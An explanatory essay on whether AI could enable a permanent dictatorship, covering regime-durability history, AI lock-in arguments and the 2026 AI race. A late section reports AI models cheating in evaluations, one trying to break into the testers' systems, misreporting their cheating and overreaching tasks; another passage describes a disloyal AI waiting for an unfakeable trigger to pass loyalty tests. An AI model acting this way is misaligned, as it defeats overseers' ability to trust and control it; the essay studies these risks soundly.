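# Permanent dictatorship as the worst outcome of winning an AI race

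## What the fear is and where it came from

In the debate over artificial intelligence, permanent dictatorship means that one person or a very small group rules indefinitely, and nobody inside or outside the regime can end their rule. Most writing about AI catastrophe concerns machines that escape human control. This fear instead supposes that engineers have solved the control problem completely, so that a very powerful AI is aligned to its operator, meaning it reliably does what that person intends, whether good or bad. The operator might intend to rule forever, and would have machines that can do the work of soldiers, police and officials and never refuse an order.

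*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats misalignment and misuse as separate causes of danger. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals people did not want, while misuse means that people deliberately do harm with a system that may work exactly as designed. Either can end in existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The chapter lists both human extinction and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as examples. Research that makes AI more obedient reduces misalignment but does nothing about a malicious operator. It may even help one, since a tyrant has as much reason as anyone to avoid an army that might turn on him.

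How capable the AI must be depends on the route to power. Transformative AI could do most of the work people do, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence would far surpass the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Conquering the world might take superintelligence, but holding a country without the consent of its army and civil service might take only machines that can replace them.

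### Dictatorship, totalitarianism, lock-in, singleton

A dictatorship is rule by one person or a small group without effective checks. It can still leave much of life uncontrolled. In its later decades, Franco's regime in Spain banned opposition parties but did not try to run every business, parish and family.

An article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours defines totalitarianism, a more extreme form of dictatorship, as a system in which the state forces its whole population into complete subservience through mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an official ideology. The Khmer Rouge regime in Cambodia was totalitarian and murdered about a quarter of the population, but it lasted only four years. Stable totalitarianism is the harshest form of permanent dictatorship, in which a state controls nearly all of life and lasts for many centuries or longer.

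Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or its values, has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. It can happen without a dictator. For example, today's governments could sign a treaty dividing up outer space and build AI systems that enforce it against every later generation.

A singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a world with one decision-maker at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) says this decision-maker can block any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic whose citizens elect its leaders and pursue whatever goals they like.

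Permanent dictatorship combines the first and third of these ideas, a dictator and lock-in. It need not be totalitarian, because a ruler whom nobody can remove might still rule mildly. It also need not cover the whole world, because a dictator at the head of one great power could last indefinitely if no rival dared attack, even while other states continued to exist. These differences matter a good deal in judging how bad such a future would be, and many arguments on the subject go wrong by assuming the worst version of all four ideas at once.

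### Emergence, domination, entrenchment

According to 80,000 Hours, a totalitarian regime can ruin the whole future only if a would-be ruler emerges, gains dominance, and then entrenches that dominance.

Authoritarian governments can easily emerge without AI. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classes about half the world's countries as autocracies, and the world is slightly less democratic than it was twenty years ago. If powerful AI arrives within a few decades, some authoritarian governments will probably still exist, as will ambitious people inside democracies.

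The leader in an AI race could dominate by force if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. 80,000 Hours cites the Gulf War as a small example of what a technological edge can do, since American superiority in precision-guided weapons and computing proved overwhelming. Superintelligence could widen such an edge by speeding up research on weapons, surveillance and cyberattack at the same time. The leader might never have to fight, because rivals who expected to lose might hand over control of critical systems under threat.

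A ruler can also gain power without force by taking over something that is already powerful, as the Nazis did with the German state. The target might be a great power or, one day, a world institution. Because autocracy is so common, 80,000 Hours suspects that the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future may be by taking over a single leading country, even if the regime never conquers another.

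No tyranny has yet entrenched itself permanently. To do so, a ruler has to shut out foreign competitors, suppress resistance at home, and keep the regime's aims fixed after the ruler's death. AI matters most at the entrenchment step because it might help with all three.

The three steps can happen in different orders. A democratic alliance might win dominance first, and a tyrant might emerge inside it a generation later. The same could happen to an agency set up to police AI worldwide. Failure at any one step would prevent permanent rule, which is a large part of why 80,000 Hours considers the outcome possible but not particularly probable. New technology could also work against a regime, for instance by helping people share information and organise resistance.

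### How the idea developed

The idea of a tyranny that never ends is older than serious thought about AI. The most famous version is George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, published in 1949. Philosophers added an account of why permanence matters so much and which technologies might bring it about.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Under this definition, it matters a great deal whether the harm is permanent. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible, but it would be an endurable disaster because humanity could eventually recover.

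A repressive world government appears twice in Bostrom's catalogue. In one version, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and permanently limits human development. In the other, a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, and the future then reflects only the idiosyncratic values of its owners or designers. Bostrom placed this second scenario directly after one in which a badly programmed superintelligence takes over, so this literature has considered the dangers of both obedient and disobedient machines from early on. Neither regime has to be cruel, and Bostrom was mainly concerned about the good things that such a world would never contain.

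Bostrom's 2006 paper on the singleton explains why a world regime would be much harder to escape than a national one. When a single state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it or invade. Some of its people emigrate, technology arrives from abroad, and reformers can learn from more successful neighbours. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so none of this can happen, and Bostrom thought that with good enough surveillance and mind control it might be "perpetually stable".

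Bostrom nonetheless saw benefits in a singleton, and thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. It could stop dangerous arms races and, if people built it well and in advance, could also keep a single state or clique from using a breakthrough such as superintelligence to harm or rob everyone else. Discussion of the subject has remained ambivalent, because an institution strong enough to prevent a takeover would itself be a target for one.

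The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on the totalitarian threat for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. According to 80,000 Hours, he worries that fear of climate change, pandemics or AI could push governments into measures, such as widespread surveillance, that leave them open to totalitarian takeover.

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord gave the bad outcome the name now in common use. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord then divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them, as the topic page on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, explains:

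- **Undesired dystopia:** nobody wants it. Rival firms or states, each afraid of falling behind, might push everyone into a world that none of them would have chosen.
- **Enforced dystopia:** some want it and impose it on the rest. Orwell's novel is the standard fictional case, and the EA Forum page suggests North Korea as an arguable real one.
- **Desired dystopia:** most people want it. Bostrom's fundamentalist world government would fit here if most of its subjects shared the faith.

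A permanent dictatorship would almost certainly be enforced at first, but it is less clear whether it would stay that way. A regime that controlled schooling and news for several generations might end up with subjects who sincerely approved of it and no one who wished to rebel. Popular support would then not be evidence that the regime was good.

People building AI have voiced the fear too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, said in a documentary interview that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". His remark included no argument or mechanism.

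### The race in December 2026

American companies lead in AI, with Chinese developers close behind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier, competing with a changing group of dozens in China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged in September that Anthropic was winning among the American companies. Estimates of China's lag depend on the measure used. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%, though the newspaper is owned by the Chinese state. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four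 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months, as Chinese labs face pressures including export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

A few months would hardly matter if progress were slow, but they could matter enormously if AI starts to do AI research, which forecasters now expect soon. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, revised its forecasts on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows AI progress. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable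 that a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the best human team in the world with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' largest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. From this they derive a 1.7-fold acceleration attributable to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their models had given an acceleration of that size less than a 4% chance by November. METR's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the forecast relies on an uncertain estimate. Still, who controls such systems would remain a near-term question unless the forecast were wrong by years.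 Whoever takes the lead might also lose it to theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive described the resulting dilemma in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next system's pre-training, the long first phase of making a model, until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Karpf had already asked why an AI company should be the one to set the pace, a question about concentrated power as much as about safety.

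An authoritarian rival is only one possible permanent ruler. A faction inside a democracy could seize power, or an elected leader could escape the control of the courts and the legislature. A victorious democratic coalition could keep its dominance permanently, and so could the authority that enforces a worldwide pause. (A pause is any deliberate halt to or limit on developing more powerful AI, by one developer, one state or all of them.) How much each possibility should weigh in the choice between building and waiting depends on whether racing or pausing makes it more likely, and on how bad it would be for the people living under it and for everything that might otherwise have come after.

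## Why dictatorships have ended so far

Nazi Germany lasted twelve years, from 1933 until the Allied armies destroyed it in 1945. Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years, from the revolution of 1917 to 1991, and no foreign army ended it. After Joseph Stalin died in 1953, his successors cut back the killing and released most of the slave labourers, and in the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev began reforms he could not control. Mao Zedong ruled China from 1949 until his death in 1976. His party still governs, but Deng Xiaoping, who won the struggle to succeed him, let farming return to private hands in all but name and moved the country towards a market economy. China remained a dictatorship but was no longer totalitarian. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78 years, since 1948, through three generations.

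### Caplan on heirs and neighbours

In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or the world got lucky. He thinks they failed through mistakes that were mostly avoidable, so a later tyrant could study the history and do better. If such regimes were bound to fail, there would be little need to worry about a permanent one.

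Caplan first argues that misery did not bring these governments down. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. His generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, and neither they nor the public pushed him into the war that ended his rule. Caplan sees every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life.

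Succession was the weak point of these dictatorships. Stalin and Mao both died in power, and neither made sure that the next leader would be like him. Nikita Khrushchev let some anti-Stalinist writers publish, and loyal Communists learned from their own party that Stalin had been a tyrant. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev in 1964 shut down that discussion but did not bring back mass murder. As they aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find, and in 1985 they settled on Gorbachev, who was 54. Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided the collapse by considering only hard-liners, just as Mao could have had Deng killed.

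On this account, heirs soften because they can see how other people live. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and they found that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can keep its future leaders from seeing this by closing the borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But a closed country cannot borrow ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove the regime at little risk to themselves. Caplan calls this trade-off the totalitarian dilemma.

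Technology could remove the first difficulty, for example by screening out secret doubters with brain scans or by keeping the dictator alive. Caplan expects better surveillance to help much less, because Stalin's successors kept a whole country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and street cameras do not reveal a sceptic in the Politburo. A world government would remove the second difficulty because, like Bostrom's bad singleton, it would have no freer neighbours. A world divided among a handful of totalitarian states, as in Orwell's novel, would have nearly the same effect, because they could all stagnate without any of them looking worse than the others.

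Caplan admits that the evidence for this is thin. There are few cases, and the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so connected that he counts them as basically one. The argument also depends heavily on the character of individual leaders. In a later blog post, Caplan (2010) wrote that Gorbachev's generation simply was not evil enough to hold on, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and survived. He was disagreeing with a fellow blogger who blamed the "moral rot" of corruption, but the two explanations are more compatible than he allows, since officials who serve for the perks may not be willing to kill for the cause. Hollander (1997) partly supports Caplan. Hollander thought the founders' belief had become a habit of mind for the Soviet leaders after Khrushchev, but that each generation still took it for granted that its goals justified its methods.

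North Korea fits the theory well in that it is the most closed of the four countries and has kept its system through two successions. Its poverty also fits, but that weakness has not been fatal so far, probably because its nuclear weapons and its alliance with China make an invasion too dangerous.

### How autocrats lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) examined authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by something other than a natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

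That danger shrinks with time. A ruler who gets away with enough purges becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whose circle can no longer credibly threaten him. Newer figures show this pattern. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, between 1992 and 2019. Of those who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31% died in office, revolts ousted 24%, and coups ousted only 10%.

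A dictator's death in office seldom ends the regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). They also reported in Good Authority that coups took place in 6% of cases in the year of the death, compared with 32% when the leader left office in some other way.

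These figures don't necessarily contradict Caplan, because his claim is about whether the harshness survives, and a regime can stay in power while changing its aims. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for 38 years after Stalin's death and would count as a success in these figures. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, most of all when he had ruled for twenty years or more. The 87% rate also makes a long run of smooth successions unlikely. With reigns of thirty years, a regime would need about 33 successions in a thousand years, and if each had an 87% chance of going smoothly, the chance that all of them did would be about 1%.

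The standard source on how long whole regimes last is *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014), which identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. It defines a regime as the basic rules, written or not, that determine which group the leaders come from and whose interests they serve, so one regime can outlast several leaders. The average leader lasted about seven years and the average regime about twice that. Monarchies were the most durable, with about a 2% chance of falling in any given year, compared with about 13% for military regimes.

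Even when a regime fell, another autocracy replaced it more than half the time, as the clerics replaced the Shah in Iran in 1979. Geddes and colleagues calculate that fewer than a quarter of all changes of leader led to democracy. A country can therefore live under dictatorship for a very long time without any one dictatorship being permanent, but each collapse gives its people another chance at democracy.

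Dictatorships also last longer than they used to. The typical one ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000, and the figure has since risen to nearly 25, according to work by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright that Democracy Digest summarises. They attribute the increase to digital tools that help governments prevent mass protest. Some of it may simply reflect that coups have become much rarer since the 1960s and 1970s. Many of the 92 autocracies in V-Dem's 2026 report are also growing more repressive, according to Fortune (2026).

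*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) catalogues more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, from 1789 to 2016. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of regimes broke down each year. In 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, about 20% did. One of the older regimes in the data is Tokugawa Japan, which the paper dates from 1615. Its shoguns kept almost all foreigners out for more than two centuries. The regime fell in 1868, fifteen years after the arrival of American warships that it could not fight off, which is what Caplan's dilemma would predict.

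### How safe a permanent ruler would have to be

If a regime has the same risk *r* of falling every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a yearly risk of 2%, the figure for the durable monarchies, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about two in a billion.

| Yearly risk of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | about 1 in a million | effectively zero |
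| 2% (monarchies) | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, a regime must keep its yearly risk below about 0.07%, roughly one-thirtieth of the risk those monarchies faced. Real risks also come in clusters. A regime that was safe in ordinary years but faced one crisis like 1848 each century, with a one-in-five chance of collapse each time, would have only about an 11% chance of lasting that long.

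A sceptic might reasonably doubt that a future dictatorship would be permanent. Many rulers have wanted to last forever, and Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but 80,000 Hours concedes that nobody has kept an oppressive regime going in unchanging form for more than about a century.

The reply is that the 2% rate is the combined effect of particular causes, nearly all of which involve people who stop cooperating, and it would fall if technology removed those causes. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the old rate will still apply, and gives a 1% chance to AI removing almost all of the risk to the regime. Because of that 1% chance, they should put the odds of a thousand-year regime at about 1%, which is millions of times higher than two in a billion.

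Still, a ruler has to eliminate almost every cause of losing power, and eliminating the biggest one is far from enough. As a rough illustration, if the 68% of removals by insiders had never happened and nothing else changed, a yearly risk of 2% would drop to 0.64%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years would rise to about one in 600. So the historical record is strong evidence against permanence for any regime that still depends on human cooperation, including one that uses AI only to spy on people more efficiently. The record is much weaker evidence about a regime that no longer needs people at all, because no such regime has existed.

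### What AI would have to replace or defeat

To get the risk that low, a ruler would need AI to deal with five groups of people, each of which has ended or changed a dictatorship before:

- Soldiers can refuse to shoot. When protests spread across Romania in December 1989, the army stopped using force against the population, and within three days the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu was under arrest, as Svolik recounts. His own side then tried and executed him. Machines would have to do the soldiers' work and obey the ruler even when he was plainly losing.
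- Officials can plot or desert. In Burkina Faso, a former loyalist of President Blaise Compaoré left the ruling party and founded what became the largest opposition party, some years before protests forced Compaoré out in 2014, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz. Frightened officials also keep bad news to themselves. AI would have to run the administration and tell the ruler the truth about it.
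- Heirs can have ideas of their own. AI would have to keep the ruler alive, pick successors who never wavered, or carry on the ruler's aims itself.
- Rebels are dangerous mainly when the security forces hesitate. Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan answered the Andijan protests of 2005 with violence, his security services carried out the orders, and he stayed in power until he died of natural causes. A ruler with obedient machines for soldiers would therefore have solved much of this problem already, though rebels might learn to sabotage the machines or turn them against him.
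- Foreign rivals rarely remove dictators, but they ended Nazi Germany and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. AI would have to conquer these rivals or hold them off indefinitely. Caplan doubted that conquest would work, because he thought it highly implausible that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself for long enough to subdue the rest.

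## An AI-run state that never changes its aims

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it technically feasible to build an institution that runs without people and pursues the same goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument does not require superintelligence.

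The institution could be a dictator's government, but it could also be a constitution that guarantees elections, a ban on certain weapons, or a church, because the method does not depend on the institution's goals. Finnveden and colleagues think some of these uses might be good, and that keeping tyranny out forever might require much of the same stability.

### Storing the aims

Regimes have always passed on their aims through teaching and texts, and both lose much of what the founders meant. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a whole mind instead, which might be a digital emulation of the founder's brain or an AI that had questioned the founder at length about hard cases. Centuries later, the regime could start it up and ask for a ruling.

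A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and machines can compare and repair digits. Suppose a regime keeps five copies in five places, and each copy has a 1% chance of going bad between one check and the next. At every check, a machine compares the copies and overwrites any odd ones with the majority version. The regime loses the original only if at least three copies go bad between the same two checks. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance of this is about 10 × 0.01³, or one in 100,000. Each further pair of copies makes the record nearly thirty times safer:

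| Copies | Chance that a majority goes bad between checks | Chance of surviving a million yearly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | effectively zero |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 19,000 |
| 7 | about 1 in 3 million | 71% |
| 9 | about 1 in 80 million | 99% |

Error-correcting codes can protect stored data from corruption using much less storage than whole copies. Computers can also protect their calculations by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer.

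The arithmetic holds only if the copies fail independently. Suppose that a shared cause, such as a bug in the program that compares them or an intruder with access to every site, ruins all of them once in a thousand checks. The majority would then fail about once in a thousand checks, a hundred times as often as the five-copy calculation predicts, and adding more copies would not help. If every copy had changed in the same way, the check would not raise an alarm. Finnveden and colleagues accept that independence is a fair assumption only for small hardware faults. They would spread the copies around the world to protect against earthquakes and meteors, but every copy would still contain any flaw in the design.

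### Keeping the machines loyal

The regime also needs AI systems that act on the record. Finnveden and colleagues count an AI as aligned if it pursues the institution's goal competently and fails only by accident, never on purpose. They assume people can eventually build such systems, although nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

Finnveden and colleagues think a regime would face an easier alignment problem than AI companies do. It would need only human-level AI. If it already dominated the world, it could ban rival systems and use slow, expensive methods that no company in a race would tolerate. The machines' values would only have to be close to the founder's, and a founder might well prefer a near match that never changes to a long line of human heirs. If alignment proves impossible, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so a failure to align the AI would probably not bring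 back ordinary politics.

A machine that starts out loyal still has to learn about the world, and learning might change its goals. Error correction cannot prevent this, because the machine may process every digit correctly and still end up with different goals. The regime could therefore reset its machines often to a tested state. Where a job needs long experience, copies with less experience could supervise. For example, an AI engineer might spend years on a design but need approval for each new idea from copies that had spent much less time on the subject.

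The regime could also test loyalty by putting a machine in a simulated crisis. Testers at least as clever as the machine should notice any flaw in the simulation that would reveal the test. But a disloyal machine, perhaps one secretly loyal to someone else, could wait for a signal that the testers cannot fake, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has managed to factorise. To catch it, the regime would have to supervise the machine whenever something unprecedented appeared, or read its goals directly from its internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a regime willing to make large sacrifices could make its AI transparent enough for its goals to be read.

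To settle a case the founder never considered, the regime could start many fresh copies of the stored mind, give each the facts in a different order, and have them debate the case. If they still disagreed, it could choose a safe option, even if it was not the best one, and keep its machines from considering the question again. A regime that was frightened enough could ban philosophy, or stop all technological progress so that no new questions arose. Even an incoherent creed could then last, because nobody would be allowed to examine it.

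### Surviving disasters and rebels

Ord puts the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have roughly a 37% chance of surviving a million years. An AI-run state should have much better odds, since machines do not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power or stored energy while volcanic dust blocked the sun.

In considering rebellion, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Its machines do all the essential work, so nobody can bring it down by going on strike or refusing an order. Rebels could still attack it, but the regime could in principle assign one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock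 would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual economic output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be $7 trillion a year, and Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to make the world much richer as well.

They doubt that a regime would need to watch people this closely. It would still have to stop anyone from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving to found a rival state in space. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, but only if those ideas could corrupt its machines. Otherwise it could let its subjects say what they liked. Their main worry is hacking, because attacks that would do only local damage today might do much wider damage in a world with a single centre of power.

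Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and rebels solid but are less sure about loyalty. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they say they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a regime could last a million years if it stayed on Earth and gave up progress. They put the chance that a trillion-year regime is feasible at 20% or more, and their best guess is above 50% so long as no alien civilisation interferes.

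"AGI and Lock-In" argues that an AI-run institution with fixed aims is feasible, but says little about how likely it is. The paper assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and arm it. It does not claim that anyone could build such an institution as soon as AGI arrives, or that many people would want to.

### Treaties, long lives and designed subjects

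*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) builds on this work and lists several ways a group could lock in its values. A regime could take a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Lie detectors and automated surveillance could find dissenters. People might alter their own minds, or their children's, so that a religious belief could never change. A world government might form by conquest or agreement, and its constitution could last for an extremely long time because no other state would compete with it.

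They also describe commitments that nobody can break. Two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies, or have "treaty bots" enforce it, and it could bind them forever even if both came to regret it. Such treaties would make world dominance less necessary for a permanent dictatorship. Two dictators who could not conquer each other might agree to guarantee each other's rule, and their successors would have no way out.

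MacAskill discusses longer lives for rulers in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also keep a ruler's body alive, but on its own this would change little. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. A longer life would matter much more to a ruler whose AI systems already prevented plots against him.

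MacAskill expects that most subjects of such a regime would support it, because the regime would have designed them to. Most new minds would be AI systems with preferences that somebody chose, and parents or governments might eventually choose children's preferences too. A state that knew its subjects would never rebel would not need to spy on them, so it would be permanent without being totalitarian.

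A ruler would not need all of this technology at the start. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure itself for twenty more, then forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the chance to prevent a permanent regime could pass long before the regime became permanent.

### Today's AI is not obedient enough

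The AI systems of 2026 fall well short of what Finnveden and colleagues assume. In July the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat in hacking exercises with set rules. One model, stuck on a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's own systems. More capable models were not consistently better or worse at following the rules.

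This should alarm a dictator, because an AI that goes outside the rules of an exercise might do the same when it controls an army. It might do so without any disloyal intent, since some of the models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. The results are also evidence against relying on easy loyalty tests, such as questioning an AI or reading its reasoning. When the institute asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

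Some evidence suggests that AI obedience is improving. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether an AI given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Supervision also seems to work for now. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that involved both overreach and deception, but no agent in any of the catalogued incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

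Still, a score of zero on one test does not show the reliability that a permanent regime needs. Even a thousand clean runs would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 330. Layers of supervision could reduce the danger, but only if the supervisors did not share the same flaw, which is the problem of the five copies again. Imperfect alignment is an obstacle to a dictator for now, but it is a poor long-term safeguard because nearly everyone who builds AI is trying to fix it. A ruler who did not wait for them to succeed might lose control to the machines.

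### Dictators are badly informed

Even perfectly obedient machines can serve a ruler badly if their information is false. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could make dictators worse at understanding the world. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that officials falsify figures when their careers depend on them, and a system trained on those figures learns the falsehoods. It may then act on them and produce more bad data. Democracies have this problem too, but they also have critics who can point it out.

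Farrell calls these arguments plausibility claims, and thinks the political scientist Eddie Yang has supplied real evidence. Yang used a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content to score 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. He found that censorship makes automated censorship less accurate. People who fear punishment don't write what they think, so the AI never learns to recognise those views and may miss them in a crisis, when people suddenly start to express them. Training on more censored posts hardly improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which was not censored, improved it significantly.

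So a repressive state may depend on freer ones for information about its own people. If it conquered them, it would lose that source.

A regime run by AGI would avoid much of this. Its machines would have no careers to protect, and they could watch what people did in private as well as what they posted. In an interview with the China scholar Rory Truex, the political scientist Molly Roberts says automation may already reduce a government's reliance on human informants whose interests differ from its own (*Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, 2026). She also expects dissidents to adapt, with each side responding to the other.

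Surveillance systems also make mistakes about individuals. Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), point out that a system needs a threshold for classing someone as a risk. A low threshold catches innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. In Truex's example, if one person in a hundred is a dissident, the system might wrongly flag another five to ten, and repressing them creates new grievances. Jennifer Pan, the other guest in the interview, says that Chinese officials are willing to accept many false alarms to avoid missing anyone.

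Whether a dictatorship is permanent depends on whether angry people can do anything about it. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, an October 2026 article for the Journal of Democracy, Lian argues that surveillance is not enforcement, because a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey. This is a strong point about every dictatorship that exists today, but it would not apply to one whose enforcers were loyal machines. Such a regime could misjudge its subjects for centuries without falling.

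An AI-run state with fixed aims could still make a fatal mistake about its rivals. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, models how this happens. Repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, so he starts to choose subordinates for loyalty over competence, and bad decisions follow. AI that was both loyal and competent would end that trade-off. But a ruler who wanted flattery could get it from an aligned AI as easily as from a frightened minister, and might start a war he was bound to lose.

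### Rulers change their minds

A dictator who lives for a thousand years may change his aims. He could grow bored, repent, or decide to hand over power. Forethought's essay allows for this, but MacAskill thinks a dictator is less likely than other people to reflect seriously, because nobody can press him to justify himself and he never has to hear an opposing view. MacAskill also suspects that people who fight their way to absolute power are unusually likely to be narcissistic or sadistic.

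If the AIs obey the living ruler, the state's aims can change whenever he changes his mind. If they instead obey the stored record of his earlier aims, he is bound by it like everyone else, and they will stop him if he tries to free anyone. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could not later revise.

This is a good objection to the claim that a regime's aims would never change. It is much weaker against the claim that a dictatorship could be permanent, because a ruler can change his mind about nearly everything else and still want to stay in power. His subjects would be hoping for mercy from one man, and he might use his machines to make sure his successor was no more merciful.

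### Nobody can foresee every invention

Printing helped to spread Protestantism, and farming favoured hierarchy over equality. A future invention might similarly upset an AI-run state in a way nobody can foresee. The usual reply is that new technology changes who rules only when the contenders are fairly evenly matched. A regime that already controlled most of the world's machines would probably get any new weapon first, or could adopt it before a small group of rebels could make much use of it. The regime might also ban research. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that civilisation might eventually reach technological maturity, when it has invented everything important and new technology no longer brings surprises.

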